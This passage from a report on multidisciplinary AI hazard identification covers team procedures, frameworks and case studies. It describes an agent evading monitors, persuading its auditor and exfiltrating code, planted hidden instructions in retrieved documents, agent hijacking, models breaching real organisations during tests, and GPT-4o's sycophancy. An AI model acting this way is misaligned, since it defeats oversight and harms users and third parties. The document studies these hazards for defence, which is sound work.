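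A transactive memory can also be wrong. If a team thinks of its virologist as "the biologist", colleagues will bring her questions about bacteria and toxins, and may treat her silence on those subjects as reassurance. The team needs to know the limits of each member's expertise.

Even the right specialist may give an answer that her colleagues can't use. A biologist may call a dangerous bacterium an "agent", which to a machine-learning researcher means a model that carries out tasks. They would soon notice this misunderstanding, but subtler ones can last. Interactional expertise helps here. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans used this term in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) for the ability to talk competently with the members of a field without being able to do their work. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, and reading alone is not enough.

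Collins, a sociologist, had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of those physicists each answered written questions about the subject, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. Because this was a single written test of one unusually committed person, it shows that interactional expertise is possible but not that it is easy to acquire.

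In the hospital example, an intrusion specialist with some interactional expertise in human factors might hear that doctors stop opening the records and realise at once that nobody would catch an altered summary. Without that expertise, he might take this as a complaint about busy doctors. Not everyone on a hazard team needs interactional expertise, but the team needs somebody with it to link each pair of fields that have to work closely together. That person still can't replace the specialist, who knows from practice when a procedure goes wrong.

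### The cost of working across institutions

A government that buys expertise from several organisations also has to pay for coordination, whereas a single employer can seat its specialists together. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects involving more universities had less coordination and produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were especially good predictors of success.

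In their statistical analysis, the lack of coordination explained why projects with more universities did worse. The analysis was observational, and projects that needed many universities may have been harder to begin with. Still, their 2005 study of 62 projects suggests that spanning institutions hinders projects more than spanning fields does. Projects that spanned more universities reported fewer good outcomes, while those that spanned more disciplines reported as many as narrower projects.

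The six organisations working on the EU's CBRN contract are in a more difficult position, which strengthens the case for paying them to meet. On this evidence, they should use the time to divide the work explicitly and explain their findings to one another.

The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) reviewed research on scientific teams in general. The committee concluded that effective teams do not emerge naturally. It linked success to how well members coordinate, share information and manage conflict, and to whether they are cohesive, understand the work in the same way, and know who knows what (transactive memory). It recommended choosing members after analysing the task, developing a shared language, writing a team charter early, and reviewing at each stage what had gone well or badly.

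The committee was cautious about all this advice because much of the evidence comes from teams outside science. It also considered the study of science teams underfunded and not yet well developed. Evaluators tend to count publications and look less at how a team works from day to day. The recommended practices are sensible and mostly cheap, but nobody knows how many more hazards a team would find by adopting them.

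### Procedures that bring out private knowledge

#### Private listing

Before the meeting, each specialist reads the same description of the model and its planned use, then lists alone the hazards she sees, the facts behind them, and anything she is relying on another field to prevent. Someone combines the lists and sends them to everyone. The team starts with the entries that appear on only one list, and nobody gives an overall verdict until the team has discussed them all.

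People who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know, according to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of a 2004 research review. Research on brainstorming also supports having people list their ideas privately. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that people working alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people talking together, largely because group members had to wait their turn to speak.

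The team should circulate everyone's written lists of facts before asking for opinions. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students wrote down everything they could remember about the candidates before their discussion, but the lists were for the researchers, and most of the partly informed groups still missed the best candidate. The students had also recorded which candidate they preferred, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

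#### Delphi rounds

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator then summarises their answers and reasons without naming anyone, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or more rounds. To identify hazards, the coordinator could use the first round to ask which hazards exist, the second to invite objections and additions, and the third to ask which hazards need urgent investigation.

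*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. In many of these studies, students forecast or estimated quantities, so the results are weaker evidence about finding hazards that nobody has listed.

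Anonymous comments make it easier to contradict a senior colleague, but they also hide each writer's expertise. A machine-learning researcher can't tell whether an unsigned comment about viruses came from a virologist. Labelling each comment with its writer's field would help, although in a small team the label would reveal who wrote it.

#### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies a question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and her confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ, but they don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and a coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically, often by averaging them.

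Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 participants, who predicted 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly by showing that people had read the same question in different ways. Similar misunderstandings seem likely in a hazard team, where "the model helps an attacker" could mean that it saves an expert an hour or that it lets a beginner complete an attack.

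IDEA needs a question with a numerical answer, so it is mainly useful for the analysis that follows hazard identification. The discussion may still uncover a missed hazard. If the intrusion specialist puts the chance of a harmful prescription at 10 per cent and the toxicologist puts it at 0.1 per cent, asking why they differ could reveal that only one of them knows about the hidden text.

#### Assigned expert roles

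At the start of the meeting, the team announces which subject each member is responsible for knowing. The chair asks each member by name for facts about that subject, and the others know whom to question.

Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) tested this with groups solving a murder mystery. Groups discussed more private clues when all the members knew who had extra information about which suspect. Telling only the experts about their extra information was not enough. Telling the whole group who knows what is probably the easiest of the four remedies, since it takes a few minutes and most specialists already have a recognised subject.

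Assigning a devil's advocate is different, because that person is given an opinion to defend rather than a subject to know. Groups with a devil's advocate have made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they have also had more personal conflict, and the benefit may shrink when the right answer is well hidden. In the hospital example, a devil's advocate could argue passionately against release without knowing about the hidden text.

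The procedures work well in sequence. Private listing and assigned roles help a team find hazards, and Delphi or IDEA can then help it judge them. Private listing and assigned roles take little effort, so a team has good reason to use both even though the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

### How closely do these groups resemble an AI hazard team?

Searches found no study that varied how specialists worked together to identify an AI model's hazards and then measured what they found. The forecasting studies described earlier compared virologists, biosecurity experts and generalists, but did not test whether a mixed group working together would have done better. Anyone designing a hazard team therefore has to rely on studies of students, executives and scientists.

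Hazard teams have some advantages over the laboratory groups. A virologist and an intrusion specialist already know their expertise differs, while the students could not tell who knew what. Hazard teams can also work together for months, look things up and return to a question.

In other ways their task is harder. A specialist may not grasp why a colleague's fact matters, whereas every student could understand what the others said about a candidate. The students also had all the facts and a short list of options, but a hazard team doesn't know how many hazards there are or whether it has the facts to find them. Because it can never be sure that there is a solution to find, it may give up and settle for general agreement too early. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve a murder and others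 that they did not. When the critical clues were private, the groups that believed they could solve it were better at finding the culprit.

Scientific collaborations resemble hazard teams more closely in many respects. COSSA's *NRC Report Offers Guidance on Team Science* lists features that make science teams hard to run, including varied membership, the need to integrate knowledge deeply, changing goals and staff, and distance between members. Hazard teams often have all of these. But a scientific team can usually publish what it learns and ask outsiders to criticise it, while hazard teams work under confidentiality agreements and security clearances. If the intrusion specialist learned about the hidden text from a classified source, she may not be allowed to tell the toxicologist, however the meeting is run.

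## Which hazards fall between fields, and why does no one own them?

A hazard can go without an owner even when an organisation employs every specialist needed to understand it. This has four main causes. Each step of a harmful project may look harmless to the people who know that kind of step best. Several teams may know about a hazard while each believes another is dealing with it. A hazard may fit none of the fixed categories the organisation uses for hazards. Or an organisational boundary may separate the people who know about a hazard from those who could act on it.

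Hazards also often go unaddressed because the person responsible knew about them but put them off when other things seemed more urgent. More specialists would not have helped in those cases, so it is worth ruling out this explanation before blaming a gap between fields.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Suppose that one in 100,000 of an AI company's customers is planning an attack that takes help from four fields, and asks the model for all four kinds of help. Among ordinary customers, 1 per cent ask for each kind for innocent reasons, and asking for one kind makes them no more or less likely to ask for the others.

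A biologist who sees only the biological request can use Bayes' rule to put the chance that it came from an attacker at about 0.1 per cent (0.00001 / [0.00001 + 0.01]), so she reasonably lets it pass. The specialists in the other three fields get the same answer for their own requests and let them pass too, so the attacker gets everything he asked for. Anyone who knew that one customer had made two of the requests would put the chance at about 9 per cent, and anyone who knew that the customer had made all four would put it at 99.9 per cent.

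The 99.9 per cent figure is right only if ordinary customers make the four requests independently, and often they don't. A university laboratory that needs one kind of help may well need the rest. If an ordinary customer who makes one of the requests has a 50 per cent chance of making each of the others, the figure for all four falls to about 0.8 per cent. So somebody has to know which combinations are normal, which takes knowledge from all four fields.

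Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some simple models of cyber risk treat their variables as independent or only weakly related, and so miss how the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones. They drew on a workshop of 22 experts and on five research traditions, including safety engineering and the measurement of cyber risk. They concluded that no single tradition was enough and that people were still working out how to combine them.

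The 2008 financial crisis is a well-known example of capable people each getting their own part right while missing the larger danger. That November, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy held a meeting about her question, and in July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her a letter with the conclusions. They wrote that most people in finance had been doing their own jobs properly, and often well by the usual measures. Mathematicians had calculated the risk in separate parts of the business and may have been right that each risk was small. But together the parts produced imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

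Besley and Hennessy's letter acknowledged that many people had warned about parts of the problem, and it also blamed wishful thinking and hubris. This account fits the duller explanation at least as well as it fits a gap between fields. Ten other economists, including Geoffrey Hodgson and Sheila Dow, then wrote to the Queen to complain that the letter had left out economists' narrow, highly mathematical training. Neither letter is a study of causes, but the crisis still shows that having many risk specialists is no protection if each is responsible for only part of the risk.

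### Hazards that each team leaves to another

A hypothetical company gives its chatbot the ability to speak in any voice. The security team knows that criminals imitate people's relatives to get money out of them, but it considers this product abuse, which the investigations team handles. The investigators close accounts after complaints and rely on the product designers to stop the model from copying real people. The designers believe the security team tested for this before launch. All three teams understand the hazard, but each expects another to deal with it.

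If pensioners then lose their savings, it will be hard to say who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He argued that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result of an official decision, because so many people contribute to it. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had little to do with it. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then nobody in particular has to answer for anything. He preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

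Members of the three teams could have found out what their colleagues were doing by asking the security team one question, so not knowing is a weak excuse. But nobody was responsible for asking, and the team that asked might have ended up with the work.

Thompson was mainly interested in judging people after the event, while the owner in a hazard log answers for a hazard beforehand. But a company that hasn't named an owner in advance will probably have trouble finding a responsible person later.

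### Hazards that fit no category

AI companies focus much of their search for severe hazards on a few categories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most published safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. In 2025 several companies added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, or models that copy themselves and adapt.

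A short list of hazards is defensible if the company explains what it left out and keeps looking for more. Few companies did either, according to a detailed rating of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The rating predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework. Raters scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Nine companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk.

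| Company | Justifies the risks it excludes | Commits to a search for unlisted risks | Defines an owner for each key risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
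| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% |

OpenAI scored highest for its exclusions, at only 50 per cent. Like Meta, it published its criteria for listing a risk, but neither company explained how the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere said it left out nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that act on their own because it considered the research on them too immature. That is a poor reason to stop looking at them, because research on any new hazard will be immature at first.

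No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA earned only a few points, for suggesting that red teaming or other tests might reveal some. OpenAI had done better in an early version of its framework, where it set up a dedicated workstream for adding risk categories and acknowledged that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

The scores for ownership are relevant to the voice feature. Microsoft scored highest because it gave designated senior executives authority over particular risks, while four companies scored zero. None of the twelve had a central group to coordinate all its risk management. Such a group would have the best chance of noticing a hazard that three teams had each left to the others.

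The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to June 2026. Its seven reviewers gave letter grades, which can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a framework of their own.

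By then Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in a new compliance document, and Meta had added loss of control to its own. The search for unlisted risks had improved less. Meta now uses threat modelling before release to help determine whether a model with new capabilities poses a new kind of risk, and Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether it should cover other areas. Anthropic relies on reading the literature, consulting experts, doing its own research and monitoring released models, but the Future of Life Institute found no specific step for identifying a new kind of risk before release. OpenAI's framework mentions red teaming and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, but these will mostly reveal new weaknesses in its systems rather than new kinds of harm.

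Narrow criteria can exclude hazards that even a thorough search has found. Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last test means that people would feel the effects at once because no workable remedy existed. This helps a company concentrate on emergencies, but a chatbot that made a million people slightly more isolated every month would probably fail that test, even if Meta employed many social scientists.

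A company may search for hazards more widely than its framework promises. Anthropic, for instance, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework did not commit the company to continuing. The raters also checked whether a commitment existed and could not judge how well any company carried it out. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to a search it never promised.

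Researchers narrow the field in similar ways. Jackson and colleagues cover only cyber and CBRN misuse and parts of the loss-of-control problem, leaving out job losses and biased algorithms. They are open about these limits, and a single paper cannot cover everything. The limits become a problem if most researchers and companies share them, as the EU more or less does by dividing its safety tender into lots. Ziosi and colleagues warn against assuming that areas with few listed problems are in good shape, since people may not understand them well enough to identify the problems. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways somebody could misuse their systems.

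Specialists sometimes create a new field for hazards that existing fields don't cover. Biology laboratories now depend on networked instruments, automated equipment and shared databases of genetic sequences. Biologists tended to trust the computers, and security specialists rarely thought about laboratories. In 2017, computer scientists at the University of Washington showed that a physical sample of DNA could carry malicious code into the computer that analysed it. The conditions were favourable, because they had first added a suitable flaw to the analysis software. A year later, Randall Murch, Jean Peccoud and others proposed a new discipline, "cyberbiosecurity", for weaknesses where the life sciences meet computing.

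The name gave people from both fields a shared subject for papers and meetings, but it does not make anyone at a particular laboratory responsible for the hazard. A university can have a biosafety officer and a head of computer security, neither of whom has inspected the software on its sequencing machines.

### Information that stops at a border

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the rubber seals in the rockets would not work properly in the cold. During a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. The NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

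The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for years and published her account in 1996. She disagreed with the many people who believed that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She explained the decision partly through structural secrecy, which means that the way an organisation divides its work and passes on reports can keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even when no one is trying to hide it. Each level of management shortens a report before passing it on, and specialists write for other specialists. A manager who receives every document has no time to read them all, so sending more documents may make the problem worse.

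Challenger also supports the duller explanation to some extent. Engineers and managers had known about damage to the seals for years and had formally classed the seals as critical. They came to accept the damage because flights kept returning safely, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. So the hazard was on record and people were responsible for it. But the engineers now thought it was worse, and that news was not passed on that night.

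AI companies face more borders than NASA did. In the example of the four requests, the attacker could take each one to a different company. Each company would then see only one ordinary request, and privacy rules or commercial rivalry would usually keep the companies from comparing their customers. Security clearances are another border, as are non-disclosure agreements, which can stop an assessor from warning one company about a weakness she found at another.

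Many of these borders exist for good reasons. A company that freely circulated its most worrying biological findings could create a new hazard. Structural secrecy is therefore harder to fix than a missing category, which a company can fix by adding a line to a document.

### Four cases

Four recent cases suggest how these causes work in practice. If a hazard had an owner who gave it low priority, we would expect to find a person or team that knew about it, had the authority to act, and decided to wait. If it fell between fields, we would expect several people to have known parts of it, but none to have both understood all of it and had the authority to act. Public accounts rarely contain enough detail to show which happened, and most come from the organisations involved.

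#### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence resembles a known danger, such as the gene for a toxin. Protein designers have AI tools that can propose a protein whose sequence is quite different but which may do the same job, so screening could miss it. Protein designers and the makers of screening software each understood their own tools, but the hazard became obvious only to someone who considered both.

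Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening programs could not reliably recognise proteins of concern that the team had redesigned on a computer with freely available tools. The work began at Microsoft and later included DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they could only predict which ones would still work.

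The team then followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw normally tell those who can fix it before telling the public. The software makers improved their programs, which then detected, on average, about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to keep their function. The team also restricted access to its most sensitive data and methods, and an international biosecurity organisation decides who may see them.

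This looks like a real gap between fields rather than a known hazard with a low priority. Two professions understood the individual steps, but neither had tested them in combination. Biosecurity experts had already worried in general terms about AI and protein design, and a weakness in screening would naturally be the screening companies' responsibility. But there is little sign that anyone had measured the weakness and decided to live with it, and the software makers helped to fix it once they had seen the evidence. Their response isn't conclusive, because a vivid demonstration can also prompt people to act on a problem they had known about and neglected.

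#### The agreeable update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to, far too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered people and could also confirm their doubts, fuel their anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI recognised that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance on the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

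The cause was a combination of changes OpenAI had made to the model, including new uses of memory and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI's staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping excessive agreeableness in check.

Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the process for releasing a model. The expert testers who tried the update were experienced model designers. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. A clinician might have recognised that behaviour as dangerous to someone in distress.

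The automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automatic tests and user trials over the testers.

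OpenAI's staff noticed the problem over the following weekend. They changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a release.

Low priority explains more in this case than in the other three. People knew about sycophancy in general, the company's own rules for the model discouraged it, and someone with authority heard the testers' doubts before the release. OpenAI also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

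Low priority is only part of the explanation. An owner has to know what a risk is to accept it, and the decision-makers seem to have heard only that the model felt a little wrong. Some researchers could have told them what this might do to a vulnerable user, but those researchers' work had no place in the release process. There was also no category for the hazard, since a user who was harming himself with the model's encouragement was not a malicious user. If OpenAI had given a psychologist the authority to delay the release, the testers' vague unease might have carried more weight, although she would still have had to argue against good test results.

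#### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organisations during tests, much as OpenAI's agents had when they broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July) reports that the Anthropic cases happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

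Setting up a test environment and supervising the test are often different jobs, which matters when the test is misconfigured. Machine-learning researchers may design the task, an infrastructure team or an outside supplier may provide the computers, and someone else may watch the results. The researchers can easily assume that the supplier has closed off the environment, while the supplier assumes the researchers have checked that it suits their test. The supervisor may be watching for a high score and have no reason to ask whether the model's targets are real.

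Each group may have left the hazard to another. A serious alternative is that the companies gave it low priority. Intrusion specialists already distrust test environments, but checking them takes time that a company in a hurry may not want to spend. A third possibility is that someone responsible for isolating the environment took the job seriously but made a mistake. Similar incidents happened at competing companies in the same year, so individual mistakes are less likely to explain them all. Choosing between the first two explanations would require knowing whether each company had assigned someone to confirm that the test was isolated before it began, and whether that person could have stopped it.

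#### Joint testing by OpenAI and two governments

The last case is a success, at least by OpenAI's account. In July 2025 the American government centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security.

The team found two previously unknown traditional security flaws. At first, it thought the product's other protections would prevent attackers from using them. It later found that the flaws became dangerous when combined with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself. In some circumstances, an attacker could then have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing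 about it.

This is probably the clearest of the four examples of steps that look harmless one at a time. The team could put the steps together because it knew about both software flaws and hijacking agents. Someone who knew only about software flaws could have stopped after the first analysis, and someone who knew only about hijacking agents might not have found the flaws.

The British institute, AISI, worked with OpenAI on a different hazard from May to August 2025. Its team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI models looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let the team see unreleased versions of those safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test the others separately. The two sides met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed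 reports of weaknesses.

Some of the reports led to changes in the product's engineering, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to more training for the systems that detect harmful requests. A report sent to only one of the groups responsible could have stalled there, which may be why frequent meetings with OpenAI's technical teams were so useful. While the arrangement lasted, it made the company and the institute much less separate.

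Low priority doesn't convincingly explain the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI describes them as novel, and it would be odd for a company to fix in a day something it had knowingly left alone, unless it feared embarrassment. AISI found specific weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, but those safeguards addressed a hazard that already had an owner. OpenAI knew that people would try to get around them, had spent thousands of hours testing them, and clearly gave the hazard a high priority.

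OpenAI had reasons to present both collaborations favourably, and its account does not compare them with the work of a team from a single field. A good cybersecurity team might have thought of the hijacking attack on its own, given another week. The case does establish that the centre's specialists had reached a reassuring conclusion about the two flaws, and that the same team had the expertise to overturn it before anyone acted on it.

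## How can one analysis join the fields and give every hazard an owner?

A team with the right specialists and a good procedure for sharing knowledge may still lack a way to look for hazards that fall between their fields. Four methods can organise the search. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work out how the people and software in charge could let them happen. Pathway models trace the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm. In open-ended red teaming, specialists explore a model without a list of hazards to look for. A table of field combinations assigns each hazard between fields an owner and a question to answer.

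### STPA

Engineers in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry use STPA and treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. A controller, which may be a person, a team, a program or an AI model, gives instructions to something else and gets feedback on the results. It can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm, for example by acting on out-of-date information.

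Mylius, who found no systematic method described in AI companies' frameworks, tried STPA on a hypothetical example from a published sketch of a safety case. In the example, an AI agent helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company wants to stop it from sending confidential code to outsiders.

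He began by listing six losses, including lost intellectual property, lost productivity and damage to the company's reputation. He then used a list of 18 hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One example is the agent sending confidential data to an outsider. Reversing this hazard gives the rule that the system must not let the agent send such data to an outsider.

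All six losses fall on the company. Mylius points out that a full analysis might also include losses to others, such as harm to national security. An analysis that begins with the company's losses will mostly find hazards that harm the company, so the specialists should be present from the start.

In the second stage, Mylius drew a diagram of who controls what. It includes the agent, its user, AI models that monitor its work, a human auditor, and the team that maintains the safeguards. Arrows show instructions going one way and feedback coming back.

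In the third stage, analysts ask what would happen if the controller didn't give an instruction, gave it when it would cause harm, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it in force for the wrong length of time. For instance, the safeguards team can shut the agent down, but it might fail to do so during a leak, do so when there was no leak, act too late, or keep the agent off long after fixing the problem. STPA suits AI models better than HAZOP does because an STPA analyst only needs to know who should give which instruction, while a HAZOP team needs a design value to compare with.

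In the last stage, Mylius asked why each unsafe instruction might be given, or a needed one left out. He worked through four examples that different specialists would recognise, though he did not assign them to professions.

| What goes wrong | Why it could happen | Who might recognise it (not in Mylius) |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards team delays a shutdown | The company wants the research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist | A researcher who studies organisations |
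| The agent remembers things between tasks when it shouldn't | The software that clears its memory has a fault, and nobody checks that it worked | A software engineer |
| The auditor approves suspicious work | The agent can send the auditor persuasive messages, and nobody reviews the auditor's decisions | A persuasion researcher |
| The agent stores information in files to use in later tasks | Automatic checks miss the pattern in many small changes | An intrusion specialist and a machine-learning researcher |

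An agent persuading its auditor is a hazard that spans fields, because it requires both a way for the agent to reach the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded. An engineer might notice only the agent's access to the auditor, and a psychologist only the auditor's susceptibility.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured search may miss. His evidence is limited, because the safety case he used for comparison was a sketch that was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team searched the same system without STPA. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He does show that one analyst, by asking the four questions, can reach subjects that belong to several professions. But a persuasion researcher would still have to test how easily an agent would persuade a real auditor.

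STPA might have helped in the cases where AI models reached real organisations during tests. An analyst who listed "confirm that the test environment is closed" as an instruction would have asked what would happen if nobody gave it. If the diagram showed no one responsible for giving it, the gap would have been obvious before the test. But this is hindsight, and someone would still have had to put that instruction on the diagram.

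### Pathway models

A pathway model describes how a harm could develop, in enough detail for people to check each step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, base theirs on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. They divide a pathway into six elements, which one of their examples illustrates:

1. The source is a feature of the AI system. Here, it can add documents from outside to the reference material it consults.
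2. The source creates a hazard, because someone could plant a document containing false information or hidden instructions.
3. In an intermediate step, the system adds this document to its reference material.
4. The danger then spreads when the system retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question and follows the instructions.
5. This leads to a second hazard, close to the harm: the system sends confidential data to an outsider.
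6. The harm falls on people's privacy and security.

Analysts can trace a pathway forwards from the source or backwards from the harm, which is useful for a mixed team. A machine-learning researcher can start from a new ability and ask what it might lead to, while a clinician or virologist can start from a harm she knows well and ask what it would require. If the two chains don't meet, the team has found a step that neither expert understands.

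To choose where to start, Wisakanto and colleagues sort the features of a system and its surroundings into four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, affordances (such as its tools and access), and the areas of life it could affect. They take one feature at a time, imagine it as strong as it could plausibly become, and hold the others fixed. They then ask whether each pair of features could open a new route to harm, make an existing one worse, or change the kind of harm it leads to.

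A pathway can lead to harm without an attacker, as when a chatbot gradually isolates its users. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" partly because the latter implies that somebody intends harm. Chin recommends traditional techniques for harms that develop in a straight line, and methods like STPA for harms that involve feedback loops. Isolation may involve such a loop, since isolated users can end up spending more time with the chatbot, which isolates them further.

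SaferAI adds numbers to its pathways using a method described by Jackson and colleagues. Its researchers choose representative combinations of attacker, target and means of attack, and use historical data to estimate the harm without AI. Experts then estimate how a model with a given score on a relevant test would change each figure. Simulations use these estimates and the experts' uncertainty to produce a range for the yearly damage. In its models of cyberattacks, SaferAI looks for changes in the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm done.

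The voice feature discussed earlier, which criminals could use to imitate people's relatives, shows why this is worth doing. All the figures below are invented.

| Part of the pathway | Without the model | With the model | Who checks the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempting the fraud | 100 | 200 | Fraud investigator |
| Calls per criminal each year | 500 | 1,000 | Machine-learning researcher |
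| Calls that convince the victim | 2% | 4% | Psychologist |
| Convinced victims whose payments go through | 50% | 50% | Bank security specialist |
| Average loss per payment | £2,000 | £2,000 | Bank security specialist |
| Total yearly loss | £1 million | £8 million | |

The fraud investigator, the machine-learning researcher and the psychologist each find that one figure has doubled, and the bank's specialist finds no change. None of them would expect an eightfold increase from their own part of the work.

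The specialists also have to see one another's figures. The bank's 50 per cent figure comes from frauds in which a stranger was on the phone. Someone who believes she has just heard her son crying may argue with the bank until it releases the money. If 75 per cent of these payments went through, the loss would be £12 million a year. The bank's specialist could work this out only if the psychologist had told him why the victims were convinced.

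Most current risk models would miss this link because they treat such figures as independent. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also warned that models covering only some of the possible scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. A company with a precise total for three well-studied frauds could believe it understood a danger it had mostly not examined. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", and they are right to accept rougher estimates in exchange for breadth when the goal is to find hazards.

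### Open-ended red teaming

Both methods start from a loss or a system feature that the team already has in mind. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers add red teaming that isn't restricted to categories chosen in advance. Company staff and outside organisations would both do it, and the company would promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings.

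One example is a model that can read much more text at once than its predecessors. A developer might have judged the biological risk by what the model learned in training, but with enough room for documents, the model can also learn from what a user gives it. The category of harm is the same, but the route to it is new, so the team has to reassess the risk. A biologist testing the model on a fixed set of questions could easily miss the new route. A machine-learning researcher might think of it at once, but would need the biologist to judge whether the extra knowledge mattered.

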